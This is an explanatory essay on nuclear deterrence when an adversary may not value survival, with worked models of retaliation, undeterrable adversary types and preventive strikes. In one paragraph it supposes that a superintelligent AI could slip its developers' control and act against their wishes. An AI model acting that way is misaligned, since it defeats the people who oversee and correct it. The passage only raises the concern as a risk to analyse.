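# Deterrence and mutual destruction when an adversary does not value its own survival

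## What does deterrence assume about the adversary?

Deterrence is the practice of discouraging an adversary from an act by persuading him that it will do him more harm than good or will not work. Most of the theory dates from the first two decades of the nuclear age, when American strategists had to work out what purpose a nuclear arsenal could serve if using it would be a catastrophe for everyone. Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Perfect Deterrence*, trace its beginning to Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of the American military had been to win wars and from now on had to be to avert them.

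Deterrence by threat of destruction assumes that the adversary cares about its own survival. Schelling (1960) noted in *The Strategy of Conflict* that threats often fail to control madmen, as they fail to control small children.

### Punishment, denial and credibility

Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt whoever commits an act, while deterrence by denial means making the act unlikely to succeed. Nuclear Policy 101's *Deterrence* (2025), a set of lecture notes, credits the distinction to Glenn Snyder, who published it in 1961. Fortifications such as the Great Wall of China and France's Maginot Line work by denial, with a mixed record, according to David Barash in History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*. Nuclear missiles aimed at cities work by punishment. They don't physically stop an army from invading and taking what it came for, but they threaten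 the invader's cities with destruction afterwards.

Strategists distinguish deterrence from compellence, which is the use of threats to make an adversary do something he otherwise would not, such as dismantle a weapons plant he already runs. According to the same lecture notes, compellence is substantially harder than deterrence.

In either case the threat has to be credible, meaning that the adversary believes the threatener would carry it out. Having the weapons is not enough. Ellsberg (1968), an economist at the American research institute RAND, argued in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, that carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, which gives the victim a reason to doubt it. Retaliating after a nuclear attack, for example, would not bring back the dead. Ellsberg listed several ways to make a threat more believable, such as making an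 irrevocable commitment or staking something that the threatener would lose by backing down. *Schelling Helped Stop the Cold War Turning Very Hot*, by Thomas Wright in The Irish Times, recounts that in 1959 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev told an American diplomat that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the United States sent tanks into Berlin. If the rockets really were automatic, the threat would not depend on anyone's willingness to fire them.

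### The deterrence condition

The adversary's decision comes down to a comparison. Let G be what he expects to gain by attacking, compared with leaving things as they are. Let L be what he would lose if the retaliation came, and p the chance, in his judgement, that it will come. He attacks when

G > p × L

Both p and L are the adversary's own assessments. L measures the loss by his values, so it need not follow the number of dead or the area burnt. If G = 10 and p = 0.5, an L of 100 gives an expected loss of 50, and he holds back. An L of 15 gives an expected loss of 7.5, and he attacks, although a more believable threat would still stop him. If L is zero or less, no value of p will deter him.

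| Loss as he values it (L) | Expected loss at p = 0.5 | His choice when G = 10 | Chance of retaliation that would stop him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | holds back | 10% or more |
| 15 | 7.5 | attacks | about 67% or more |
| 8 | 4 | attacks | none is enough |
| 0 | 0 | attacks | none is enough |
| −20 | −10 | attacks | none is enough |

In the row with L = 8, the adversary dislikes the punishment but wants the prize more, so even certain retaliation will not stop him. A threat therefore fails whenever L is smaller than G, even if the adversary is not indifferent to death. In the last row, he regards destruction as a reward, so a more credible threat makes the attack more attractive.

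Denial lowers G, the other side of the comparison. If the attempt requires the adversary to give up something he values and has little chance of success, G can fall to zero or below, and then even a man who does not care what happens to him afterwards has no reason to try.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, argued that the Soviet Union would refrain from a nuclear attack only while waiting looked better than striking in its own calculations, so American policy had to ensure that it always did. He measured the outcomes in utilities, which are numbers assigned so that a person choosing among gambles always prefers the one with the highest average. Washington could not observe the Soviet utilities directly, so Ellsberg treated them as American estimates, about which the Americans could not be certain.

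### Second strikes and the stable balance

An arsenal that an enemy can destroy on the ground adds little to p. In the late 1950s many people believed that a handful of hydrogen bombs would deter anybody. The commentator Richard Rovere imagined ten thousand Soviet warheads against ten American bombs on ten obsolete bombers, and thought that aggression would still appeal "only to an insane adventurer". Albert Wohlstetter, in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, objected that this example assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets, and that even if they did, shelters and a modest civil defence might keep the damage tolerable. He did not need to dispute Rovere's exception for the insane adventurer, and left it unchallenged.

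On this argument, a deterrer needs second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate. President Kennedy made this American policy in his 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quoted. He asked for enough retaliatory forces to survive a first strike, get through the enemy's defences and inflict "unacceptable" losses. Which losses are unacceptable depends on what the enemy values, so the standard is hard to apply to an enemy with unusual values. When both sides have such forces, the result is mutual assured destruction (MAD), a standoff in which each can destroy the other even after suffering the first blow.

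Zagare and Kilgour, who complain that scholars use the word "stable" loosely, define a stable deterrence relationship as one in which the status quo is likely to survive. Schelling explained the mechanism with a gunfight between two men who can each kill the other. If whoever shoots first lives, each has a reason to shoot and a reason to fear that the other is about to. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by shooting first. For Schelling, then, the balance is stable only when neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

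Ellsberg's scheme puts a number on the fear. Call the value of continued peace W, the value of striking first F, and the value of suffering the other side's first strike S. If a government thinks there is a chance q that the enemy will strike, waiting is worth (1 − q)W + qS to it. Waiting beats striking as long as q stays below

(W − F) / (W − S)

which Ellsberg called the critical risk. Set W at 100 and S at 0, purely for illustration. If a surprise attack would disarm the enemy, F might be 90, and the critical risk is then only 10 per cent, so that an ambiguous radar signal could be enough to start a war. If the enemy's submarines would survive and retaliate, F might be 20, and the government would wait unless it thought an attack at least 80 per cent likely.

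Schelling gave the odd advice that each side should protect its weapons ahead of its people, and he hoped that no one would find a way to detect missile submarines. He also showed that having more missiles can be safer than having fewer, so disarmament does not necessarily increase safety. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack in order to deter it, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Schelling thought the model too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races.

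All these results rest on the assumption that S and F fall when cities are destroyed. Zagare and Kilgour doubt that the costs of war matter as much as the classical theorists believed. They see no compelling reason to think that prohibitive costs keep states from going to war, an argument they note Norman Angell made shortly before the First World War. They are criticizing the theory as applied to ordinary governments, and an adversary who does not value survival is a harder case for it.

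### Rational people who are willing to die

"Rational" has a narrow meaning in this literature. For Schelling, rational behaviour comes from a conscious calculation of advantages based on an explicit and internally consistent set of values. The definition doesn't restrict what those values are, so a man who ranks the victory of his faith above his own life, and picks the act that best serves that ranking, meets it. The L he assigns to his own death is small, or negative if he expects a reward for it. He attacks even though he has heard the threat, believes it and has calculated correctly.

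An undeterrable adversary is one whom no available threat of punishment would keep from acting. Dictators, fanatics and psychopaths are the usual candidates, but being undeterrable and being mad are different things, and neither implies the other. Schelling observed that irrationality can take many forms, among them disorderly values, faulty calculation and an inability to receive messages. A commander who panics at a false alarm may still want to live. Ellsberg likewise allowed that a Soviet attack might result from impulse, poor coordination or the unauthorised action of a subordinate. Better warning systems and tighter control over launch orders help prevent such failures, but they do not stop an adversary who understands the threat and chooses to attack anyway.

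Schelling wrote that his theory "degenerates" where the two sides have no common interest at all, even in avoiding mutual disaster. It can still apply to an adversary who totally hates his enemy, as long as he would rather not be destroyed along with that enemy.

### Whose survival?

Saying that an adversary "does not value survival" could mean that he is willing to lose his own life, the regime's hold on power, the nation and its people, or the cause he believes he serves. A nuclear strike on cities destroys much of a nation, but a leader in a deep bunker may survive it. A regime may survive losses that no elected government would accept. A cause can benefit from the death of everyone who fought for it if their example attracts others.

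Much of classical deterrence theory does not distinguish between what a state wants and what the people inside it want. Zagare and Kilgour trace the theory's roots to a tradition that treats states as egoistic, rational and undifferentiated units. On that view, the adversary is a single actor that wants to be secure.

The Irish Times article retells an example of Schelling's in which the United States proves that it plans no surprise attack by sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia for a year, since no president would dare to face the parents. The arrangement is a modern exchange of hostages, and Schelling thought the nuclear balance was one too, with whole cities in place of the children. But in this telling, the parents' anger restrains the president because it threatens his office. For the arrangement to restrain a ruler whom parents cannot remove, he would have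 to care about the children for their own sake.

The leader's position also affects how much he values peace. Ellsberg listed uprisings and setbacks at home among the changes that could undermine deterrence, because they make the outcome without war look worse. In the illustration above, with F at 20 and S at 0, suppose W drops from 100 to 25 because the ruler, who fears death as much as before, now expects his rivals to overthrow and kill him even if there is no war. His critical risk drops from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. If W falls below 20, he prefers to strike even when he is sure nobody is about to attack him.

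### Striking first

If no threat will deter an adversary, a government can still try to deny him success, or it can destroy his means of attack before he uses them. A pre-emptive attack means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. A preventive attack is meant to stop a danger expected later, and the classic case is Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. International law generally accepts true pre-emption as self-defence, but usually not prevention.

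Pre-emption and prevention also have different motives. A government pre-empts because it would rather strike first than second, but secure retaliatory forces on both sides remove most of that advantage. It attacks preventively to fight before the enemy grows stronger. Doubts about whether a future enemy will respond to threats are mainly relevant to prevention. They also make prevention a gamble, because the attacker accepts a certain conflict now based on a guess about what that enemy will value in several years.

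People now apply the same reasoning to the companies and governments that build advanced AI. The worry is that a developer will build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, and lose control of it, so that it acts against its makers' wishes and nobody can stop it. Developers who lost control might die along with everyone else. Whether that prospect restrains them depends, as in the nuclear case, on how likely they think it is and how much they mind. If it does not restrain them, other states may consider destroying their data centres first.

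## Which adversaries might not respond to a threat of destruction?

The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror made an early systematic study of this question in *Crazy States* (1971). He defined a crazy state as one that has very aggressive goals, accepts heavy losses and large risks to pursue them, and is willing to break the accepted rules of international conduct. A state can fit this definition even if its leaders are sane and choose their means sensibly. Other countries need to worry about it only if it also has the forces to act on its goals.

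In the previous section, an adversary attacks when G > p × L. Dror's definition combines several reasons for attacking that this comparison separates. An adversary may attack because he wants the prize enormously (high G), does not mind the punishment (low L), or does not believe it will come (low p). Different measures would stop him in each case. The table sorts six adversaries in this way, though a real person can fit more than one row.

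| Adversary | How his comparison differs | What might still move him |
|---|---|---|
| Fanatic | G is very large, and L may be small or negative | a threat to the cause itself, or a religious reason to yield |
| Insulated ruler | L is a small part of his country's loss | threats to his own life, office or wealth; payment |
| Cornered leader | peace is as bad for him as defeat | a safe way out of office |
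| Psychopath | other people's deaths hardly count in L | threats to himself |
| Person who wants general destruction | L is negative | denial only |
| Leader who misreads the threat | his estimate of p or L is too low | better information |

### Fanatics

Althaus and colleagues, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, define fanaticism by three traits: complete certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including mass violence. The most devoted fanatics will die for the cause. They count only three authoritarian states clearly governed by such ideologies today: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together have about 2 per cent of the world's population.

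*God, nations and Deterrence* (Bar, 2011) shows that religious belief can change every term in the comparison. A commander who expects God to fight on his side is more confident of winning and less afraid that the enemy's strike will succeed. A soldier who expects Paradise has a low or negative L. If he also believes that those who refuse to fight go to hell, peace becomes worse for him, so G, which he measures relative to peace, rises. Believers whose community spans many countries may regard the ruin of one as a local defeat. Someone who thinks the world is about to end has no reason to fear a punishment that would come afterwards.

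In some of the traditions Bar describes, fighting a much stronger enemy proves one's faith, and God's help depends on that proof. A display of overwhelming force could therefore make an attack more attractive.

Bar also finds religious reasons for restraint. Shiite jurists can set other rules aside in the public interest, and in 1988 Iran's supreme leader ruled that preserving the Islamic regime took precedence even over prayer and fasting. Bar calls this ruling an "escape valve". A government that accepts it wants to preserve the regime, which an enemy can threaten. Threats may also begin to work again on people who believe a prophecy when the promised intervention fails to come and they have to explain why.

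He is less clear about leaders whose followers think they speak for God. He suggests that such a leader may be easier to deter than a council, because he can reverse himself and present the reversal as God's will, whereas council members tend to compete to appear the most zealous. But he also concludes that religions with infallible leaders are particularly immune to deterrence. Both claims could be true, because a leader who is able to reverse himself may not want to.

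Much of this evidence comes from scripture and doctrine, which are a doubtful guide to what rulers do. A preacher told the Crusaders not to fear death in God's battle, but Bar notes that they and their Muslim opponents made truces and avoided fighting when they had to. Shabtai Zvi, whom many Jews took for the Messiah, converted to Islam when he faced execution. Althaus and colleagues write that literal belief in heaven and hell makes deterrence impossible, citing interviews with failed suicide bombers. That seems too strong as a claim about governments, because the bombers had already set out to die and were not running a state.

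### Rulers who bear little of the loss

Even a ruler with no unusual beliefs might ignore a threat to his country if most of the harm would fall on other people. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models this and defines a leader's political bias, B, as his share of the gains from a war divided by his share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with B = 1 faces the same balance of gains and losses as the country does. A dictator who would keep 10 per cent of any conquered wealth but owns only 5 per cent of the wealth at home has B = 2. The gains may also include personal power or glory.

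In one of their examples, two countries have wealth of 100 each and an equal chance of winning. War costs each side 10 whatever happens, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. For the attacking country as a whole,

expected gain = 0.5 × 40 = 20

expected loss = 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30

so war is a bad bargain. The leader, however, weighs the gain by his bias. He attacks when 20B > 30, which means whenever B is above 1.5. The dictator with B = 2 expects to gain 2 (10 per cent of 20) and to lose 1.5 (5 per cent of 30), so he goes to war.

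Heavier retaliation would deter more leaders, but not all of them. If it raised the damage from war from 10 to 60, the expected loss would be 80, and only a leader with B above 4 would attack. That would stop the dictator in the example but not one with B = 5. As a ruler's stake in his country shrinks towards zero, B grows without limit, until even the destruction of the whole country would not deter him. He might still respond to a threat against things he does have a stake in, such as his bunker, his bodyguards or his money abroad.

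A target country might also avoid war by paying the attacker. In the original example, a target with an unbiased leader would give up as much as 10 to avoid war, which is enough to buy off any attacker whose bias is no higher than 3. If the attacker's bias is higher, no payment is acceptable to both sides. The attacker must also keep the peace after taking the money, and often nobody can make him. Jackson and Morelli give a second example in which a payment of 10 strengthens the recipient so much that he attacks anyway, while a payment of 8 would have prevented the war.

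The model covers wars fought for wealth between leaders who know the odds, and it doesn't provide a way to measure an actual ruler's bias. Bias is probably highest in a personalist dictatorship, where no institution can check or remove the leader. But elected leaders can be biased toward war too, for instance if a war would help them win the next election, and fear of losing office after a defeat can push a leader's bias below 1. A government that shares its people's interests may also want war. Althaus and colleagues point out that when much of the population adopts a fanatical ideology, the people may be as eager for war as their rulers.

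### Leaders with nothing left to lose

In the previous section, Ellsberg's critical risk fell sharply once a ruler expected his rivals to kill him even in peacetime. Political scientists call the resulting behaviour "gambling for resurrection", a phrase George Downs and David Rocke used in a 1994 article on leaders and the publics they answer to. The public often cannot tell whether a war was a sensible decision, so it judges the leader by the result and removes him if he loses. A leader who is already losing then has a reason to fight on or escalate, because he has little more to lose from further defeat and a lucky victory would save him.

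Suppose a ruler is sure to be violently overthrown if he does nothing. He values staying in power at 100, and being overthrown or killed at 0. An attack has a one-in-five chance of a victory that would keep him in power, but if it fails, he dies. Attacking is therefore worth 20 to him, while peace is worth 0. Doubling the retaliation makes no difference, because a failed attack would already kill him.

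He would choose exile over the attack if he valued the terms at 30. Denial makes the attack less likely to save him, so a less attractive offer would be enough. If the attack had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving him, it would be worth 1, and he would accept an exile he valued at 2. But he has to believe the offer will be honored, and a later government could withdraw his immunity.

Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that leaders are most likely to be in this position in regimes that repress their opponents but cannot fully control them, because there even a modest defeat can bring exile, prison or death. Such leaders have little reason to settle for a small loss. Democratic leaders who lose a war usually lose office but keep their lives and liberty, and highly repressive dictators can often survive a modest defeat. Goemans tested the argument mainly on the First World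 War, in which Germany's rulers raised their war aims as their prospects got worse.

Milder versions of the gamble occur in democracies. Marginal Revolution's *War Politics* (2004) describes a model by Gregory Hess and Athanasios Orphanides in which voters judge an American president on his handling of both war and the economy. If the economy is doing well, he can win re-election without proving he can handle a war. A recession counts against him, and a war gives him a chance to show his ability as a war leader.

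These studies deal with conventional wars, in which a leader who gambles has some real prospect of winning. They are good evidence that frightened leaders take risks that are bad for their countries, but weaker evidence that such a leader would launch an all-out nuclear attack, which he would have almost no way to survive.

### Psychopaths

Psychopathy is a pattern of callousness, lack of empathy, grandiosity, manipulation and persistent aggression. Researchers usually measure it with a 40-point checklist, scored from an interview and the person's records. *Punishment and psychopathy* (Gregory, Blair and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual threshold as 30 points in North America and 25 in Europe. Psychopathy matters for deterrence because many psychologists have suspected that psychopaths fail to learn from punishment.

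Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, tested the idea on 60 white male prisoners, who had to learn when to respond on a computer task and when to hold back. In one version they could win or lose money, and in the other they could only try to avoid losing it. When there was money to win, the psychopaths failed to hold back significantly more often than the other prisoners. When the only goal was to avoid losing money, they did just as well as the others. The first result is the relevant one for deterrence, because a threat is needed only when an adversary has something to gain by acting.

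Later results are mixed. In *Autonomic responsivity during passive avoidance in incarcerated psychopaths*, Arnett, Howland and colleagues (1993) found no difference between psychopaths and other prisoners in learning to avoid punishment, although the psychopaths had lower heart rates and weaker skin responses after being punished.

Gregory and colleagues scanned the brains of 12 violent offenders with psychopathy, 20 violent offenders without it, and 18 men who had committed no offences. All the violent offenders had antisocial personality disorder, a lasting pattern of impulsive and antisocial behaviour. The men chose between two pictures to win or lose points, and after 20 or 25 rounds the researchers switched which picture won points. The three groups made similar numbers of errors, but the task was intended to keep performance similar, so this is only weak evidence that psychopaths learn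 normally. When the switch led to a punished error, two brain regions were more active in the psychopathic men than in the other offenders. The researchers concluded that psychopaths process punishment in an unusual way, and that the common view of them as simply less sensitive to it is mistaken. This conclusion is tentative because the study included only 12 psychopathic men.

Pooled studies suggest a real but small effect. *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy* (Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) combined 94 samples, totalling 7,340 people, to test whether psychopaths have trouble changing course once they are set on a response. The correlation was 0.20, so psychopathy accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. There were also signs that journals had favoured positive results. *Psychopathy and response inhibition*, a review of tasks in which people must stop themselves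 from responding, reports a weaker correlation of −0.14 across 17 studies and 1,394 people.

Even this much probably does not carry over to heads of state. Prisoners offended and got caught, whereas a head of government has usually outlasted capable rivals. The meta-analysis *Executive functions in psychopathy* (2024) linked poor self-control to the antisocial and disinhibited traits of psychopathy, but linked interpersonal traits such as boldness to no deficit and, in some cases, to better performance. A psychopath who reached high office would presumably be bolder and less impulsive. Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, tested 98 students in two experiments and found that those with stronger psychopathic traits learned no worse, although some details of how they learned differed.

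The experiments also measure how people learn from punishment they have experienced, which matters less in a nuclear crisis. PsyPost's *People with psychopathic traits fail to learn from painful outcomes* reports that people with such traits soon return to their earlier beliefs after a painful result. But a threat of nuclear retaliation has to work the first time, on someone who has heard about the punishment and never felt it.

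Callousness towards others is also different from indifference to one's own death. Althaus and colleagues contrast fanatics, many of whom will sacrifice themselves, with malevolent people, who are highly narcissistic, psychopathic, sadistic or manipulative. Malevolent people are generally self-centred. A psychopathic ruler would therefore resemble Jackson and Morelli's biased leader, who counts little of his country's loss as his own, but threats to him personally or to his power should still affect him. Althaus and colleagues also judge from history that the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strongly malevolent traits. If so, the people most willing to die for such a movement may not be the ones who decide whether it goes to war.

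### People who want everyone dead

In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres discusses "omnicidal agents", people who would kill all of humanity if they could. They include some apocalyptic believers, radical environmentalists who think the Earth would be better off without people, and solitary killers who hate everyone. Some omnicidal agents believe that only preventing suffering matters, which can make a painless end to all life look like a good outcome.

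For such a person, L is negative because retaliation would complete the destruction he began. Most fanatics, however, want their side to win and someone to survive to enjoy the victory.

People can believe that the world will soon end without wanting to end it. Bar describes the Ghost Dance, a movement that spread among the Lakota Sioux in 1890. Its prophet, Wovoka, foretold that new soil would bury the whites and restore the prairie, and he preached against fighting because the prophecy would come true without it. Traditional Shiite scholars likewise expect a hidden imam to return at the end of days, and they have usually been pragmatic about stronger powers in the meantime.

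Threats are useless against an omnicidal agent, so defenders must rely on denial, which means keeping the weapons out of his reach or catching him before he can use them. He may need help, and his helpers may want to live. A lone attacker avoids that problem but has fewer resources. A head of state who secretly wanted everyone dead would be much more dangerous, though he would still depend on officers who probably did not share his aim.

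### Leaders who disbelieve or misread the threat

The last adversary has ordinary values and wrong information. The man in the previous section with G = 10 and L = 100 held back because he thought the chance of retaliation was 50 per cent. If he thought it was only 5 per cent, he would expect to lose 5 and would attack. An observer might conclude that he did not care about being destroyed.

Disbelieving a threat is often reasonable, because governments have an incentive to exaggerate their resolve and their enemies learn to discount what they hear. Leaders also rely on subordinates for information, and in a dictatorship those subordinates may be afraid to deliver bad news. Ideology can also make leaders overconfident. When the jihadist group ISIS set out in 2014 to create a caliphate across Iraq and Syria, it had perhaps tens of thousands of fighters and a budget of around $2 billion, and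 the United States supported its opponents. Althaus and colleagues give this as a case of fanatical overconfidence, though it is hard to say how much the group's leaders expected to win and how much they were simply willing to lose.

A laboratory study of ordinary people suggests that better information can correct some failures to respond to punishment. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (2023), some participants kept choosing actions that brought them punishment. They disliked the punishment as much as everyone else did but misunderstood what caused it. Many changed their behaviour once the experimenters explained the connection, but others did not. The stakes were far lower than in a war, and the participants had little reason to suspect the experimenters of bluffing. A hostile government would suspect a bluff, so the explanation would have to come with evidence, such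 as forces it can see or a commitment that would be damaging to break.

### "Irrational" as a label for enemies

An attack alone rarely shows which of these adversaries carried it out, and calling the attacker irrational lets people avoid finding out. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson made a related complaint in *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999), arguing that Western writers tended to portray Third World leaders as too impulsive or fanatical to be trusted with nuclear weapons while taking the steadiness of their own governments for granted. The same objection applies to Dror's category, since somebody has to decide which goals are too aggressive and which rules count as accepted.

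Weak countries sometimes start wars that they expect to lose. In Jackson and Morelli's model, this can be a sound decision by a leader who would take much of the gain and bear little of the loss, even though it looks like madness if one thinks of the country as a single person.

The objection means that an enemy's hostility, cruelty or strange beliefs don't prove that threats won't work on him. A government that wrongly takes an insulated dictator for a madman may give up on deterrence and attack him first, when a threat to him personally would have been enough. But some people do want to die for a cause, and a government that assumes every enemy can be deterred could make a fatal mistake.

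## What happens to stability when an adversary may be undeterrable?

A government usually has to choose a policy before it knows what kind of adversary it faces. Game theorists call the private facts about a player, such as what he values, his type, and they represent uncertainty by giving each possible type a probability. Let q now stand for the probability that the adversary is undeterrable. As q rises, a commitment to retaliate becomes less worthwhile and a first strike more so, and governments that would never have started a war may begin to fear one another. The numbers in the examples are all illustrative, and nobody has a reliable way to measure q for a real government.

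### Committing to retaliate

Suppose a government can bind itself to retaliate against any attack, and can show the adversary that it has done so. A deterrable adversary who would otherwise have attacked now holds back, which is worth B to the government. An undeterrable one attacks anyway, and the government then has to carry out a retaliation it would rather have withheld, at a cost of R. The cost might include a longer war, further strikes on its own cities and the deaths of people who had no say in the attack. The commitment pays when

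(1 − q) × B > q × R

which is the same as

q < B / (B + R)

With B = 50 and R = 150, the limit on q is 0.25. The government should commit at q = 0.1, where it expects to gain 45 and lose 15, but not at q = 0.4, where it expects to gain 30 and lose 60. With these values, a government can sensibly rely on deterrence even if it thinks there is a one in five chance that deterrence will fail completely.

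The limit changes considerably if the adversary's behaviour is less certain. If a deterrable adversary had only a one-in-five chance of attacking without the commitment, the commitment would prevent much less, so B would fall to 10 and the limit to about 0.06. If instead an undeterrable adversary would attack only half the time, the expected cost would fall to 75 and the limit would rise to 0.4.

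The government also needs some way to bind itself. It could build a machine that retaliates automatically, but Slantchev (2014) warns in his lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, that such a machine is extremely dangerous if there is even a tiny chance of error. During the Cold War, he writes, the United States kept many of its bombers in the air at all times, and in a crisis they set off for their targets automatically. If a recall order had failed to reach them, they could have started a war after the crisis was over. Under the "fail-safe" rule, the bombers flew to points outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack. This made accidental war less likely, but an enemy could prevent retaliation by cutting the bombers' communications.

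The chance of error lowers the limit on q. If a false alarm would do 500 units of harm and has a 2 per cent chance of happening, the commitment adds 10 units of expected harm whether or not the adversary is deterrable, and the limit falls from 0.25 to 0.2. If the chance is 10 per cent, the added harm is 50 units, which cancels the whole benefit even when the adversary is certainly deterrable.

Another method is to hand the decision to people who are more willing to act. Slantchev mentions serious proposals to give the Germans direct control of NATO nuclear weapons in Europe, because a German threat to use them on an invading Soviet army would be more believable than an American one.

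### Whether to carry out a threat that has failed

In this example, only an undeterrable adversary attacks a government that has committed itself. Once attacked, the government therefore knows that q was really 1 and that retaliation cannot influence this adversary. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka asked what a morally decent government should do about a threat it would have no good reason to carry out.

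He considered cases that meet four conditions: intending to retaliate against innocent people is probably the only way to prevent a terrible wrong; the intention would very likely work; the retaliation would do about as much harm as the wrong, or less; and if the wrong happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. In his later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka replaced the comparison of harms with a requirement that the probabilities and harms together substantially favour having the intention. This brings his definition close to the inequality above, provided B and R count harm to everyone. A case can then qualify even if the retaliation would do three times as much harm as the attack, as long as q is low enough.

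Kavka drew three paradoxical conclusions:

- It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.
- A rational and morally good person cannot form that intention, because he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to act on it.
- He may therefore have a duty to corrupt himself, for example through some kind of re-education that makes him vengeful enough to mean the threat.

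A government that is already vengeful enough might even do wrong by becoming less vengeful. Kavka admitted that bluffing would usually be a promising alternative, so cases that meet all his conditions are rare and arise only if the adversary would probably see through a bluff.

President Jimmy Carter had a similar problem. According to S. M. Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2016), he seemed so scrupulous that no one could believe he would preside over massive nuclear retaliation. In 1980 he signed a directive to prepare the United States to fight and win a prolonged nuclear war. Amadae argues that strategists preferred this posture because it gave retaliation a purpose, victory, whereas destroying a country after deterrence has failed serves none. In the terms used above, they were trying to reduce R. It is unclear whether anyone could have won such a war.

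The philosopher David Gauthier at first rejected Kavka's distinction between intending to retaliate and retaliating. In 1984 he argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is rational to carry it out when it fails to deter. Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) similarly argues that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defence of deterrence. A puzzle of Kavka's helps explain Gauthier's new position. An experimenter offers a man a million dollars if, at midnight, he intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make him ill for a day, and he keeps the money whether or not he drinks. Kavka thought it would be irrational to drink, which makes the intention hard to form. Gauthier thought the man should drink, because someone who forms the intention and keeps to it ends up better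 off than someone who never formed it. A failed threat doesn't pass this test, because the threatener has suffered the attack anyway and retaliating leaves him worse off than if he had never made the threat.

Gauthier allowed an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. Suppose a government has deterred five opponents, gaining 50 each time, and a sixth ignores its threat. It would lose 150 by retaliating but still be 100 better off than with no policy of threats, so it can rationally retaliate. If it had deterred only two opponents, it would be 50 worse off and should not retaliate. No past successes can make up for carrying out an "apocalyptic" threat, Gauthier's term for one that would bring utter disaster on the threatener. Gauthier concluded that a rational person cannot sincerely make such a threat.

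The same change of view applies to adversaries who have made themselves undeterrable. Parfit (2001) imagined someone with a settled disposition to ignore threats, who then meets a person ready to kill them both. Gauthier's earlier theory implied that it was rational to ignore even this threat. On his later theory, it is no longer rational to act on the disposition, because it has plainly stopped making the man's life go better. That is some comfort if the adversary reasons as Gauthier recommends, but a man who prefers to die has no such reason to give in.

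David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, sided with Kavka. He argued that forming an intention to retaliate is a different act from later retaliating, so one can approve of the first and condemn the second without contradiction. If American deterrence worked as Kavka described, the crews of US missile submarines would be both great patriots and ready to commit massacres. But Lewis thought the puzzle had nothing to do with the deterrence the United States actually practised. He noted that a country can deter in other ways, including by leaving the enemy unsure what might happen.

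Lewis seems right to separate the decision to commit to retaliation from the decision to retaliate in the example above. At q = 0.1, committing is a good gamble that turns out badly one time in ten, and retaliating is still pointless when it does. A government might nevertheless retaliate to influence other adversaries through its reputation.

### Striking first or waiting

If a government thinks q is too high for threats, it may consider destroying the adversary's weapons before he can use them. Let a be the chance that an undeterrable adversary will attack if left alone, and D the damage he would do. Deterrable adversaries stay quiet, so by waiting the government expects to lose q × a × D. A first strike costs K and removes a share s of the danger, leaving the rest. Striking is better when the danger it removes is greater than its cost:

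s × q × a × D > K

or

q > K / (s × a × D)

With D = 100, a = 0.5, s = 0.6 and K = 12, the threshold is 12 / 30, or 0.4. If q = 0.2, waiting has an expected loss of 10. Striking has an expected loss of 16, with 12 from the strike itself and 4 from the remaining danger, so the government should wait. If q = 0.7, the expected loss is 35 from waiting and 26 from striking, so it should strike.

| Change to the example | Strike only if q is above |
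|---|---|
| None | 0.4 |
| The strike removes 30% of the danger, not 60% | 0.8 |
| The strike removes 10% of the danger | never worthwhile |
| The chance of attack is 25%, not 50% | 0.8 |
| The strike costs 32, not 12 | never worthwhile |
| The attack would do 1,000 of damage, not 100 | 0.04 |

The last row supports striking on slight suspicion when the danger is enormous only if the expected loss from striking stays at 12. That is unlikely, because the adversary may be an ordinary one who would have left everyone alone but, once struck, fights back with the same weapons. Suppose the loss of 12 consists of 2 for the operation itself and a 10 per cent chance of retaliation that does 100 of damage. If the weapons can do 1,000 of damage, the expected loss rises to 102 and the threshold goes back up to 0.34. If the chance of retaliation in the original example is 30 per cent, the expected loss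 is 32 and the strike is never worthwhile.

The calculation also treats the decision as final, although a government that waits can often strike later. Let q be 0.5, which is above the threshold. Striking immediately has an expected total loss of 22, against 25 for waiting and doing nothing. Suppose a spy is about to find out for certain which type the adversary is. If the government waits for the report and strikes only if he is undeterrable, its expected loss falls to 16, because it avoids the losses from striking an adversary who was never going to attack.

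Waiting for the report loses its advantage if the adversary can hide or bury his weapons in the meantime. Suppose a strike would remove 60 per cent of the danger now but only 20 per cent after the delay. Striking after the delay is then not worthwhile even if the report is bad, and the expected loss of waiting goes back up to 25, so the government does better to strike at once. Arguments for preventive attack often depend on the claim that the chance to strike effectively is about to disappear.

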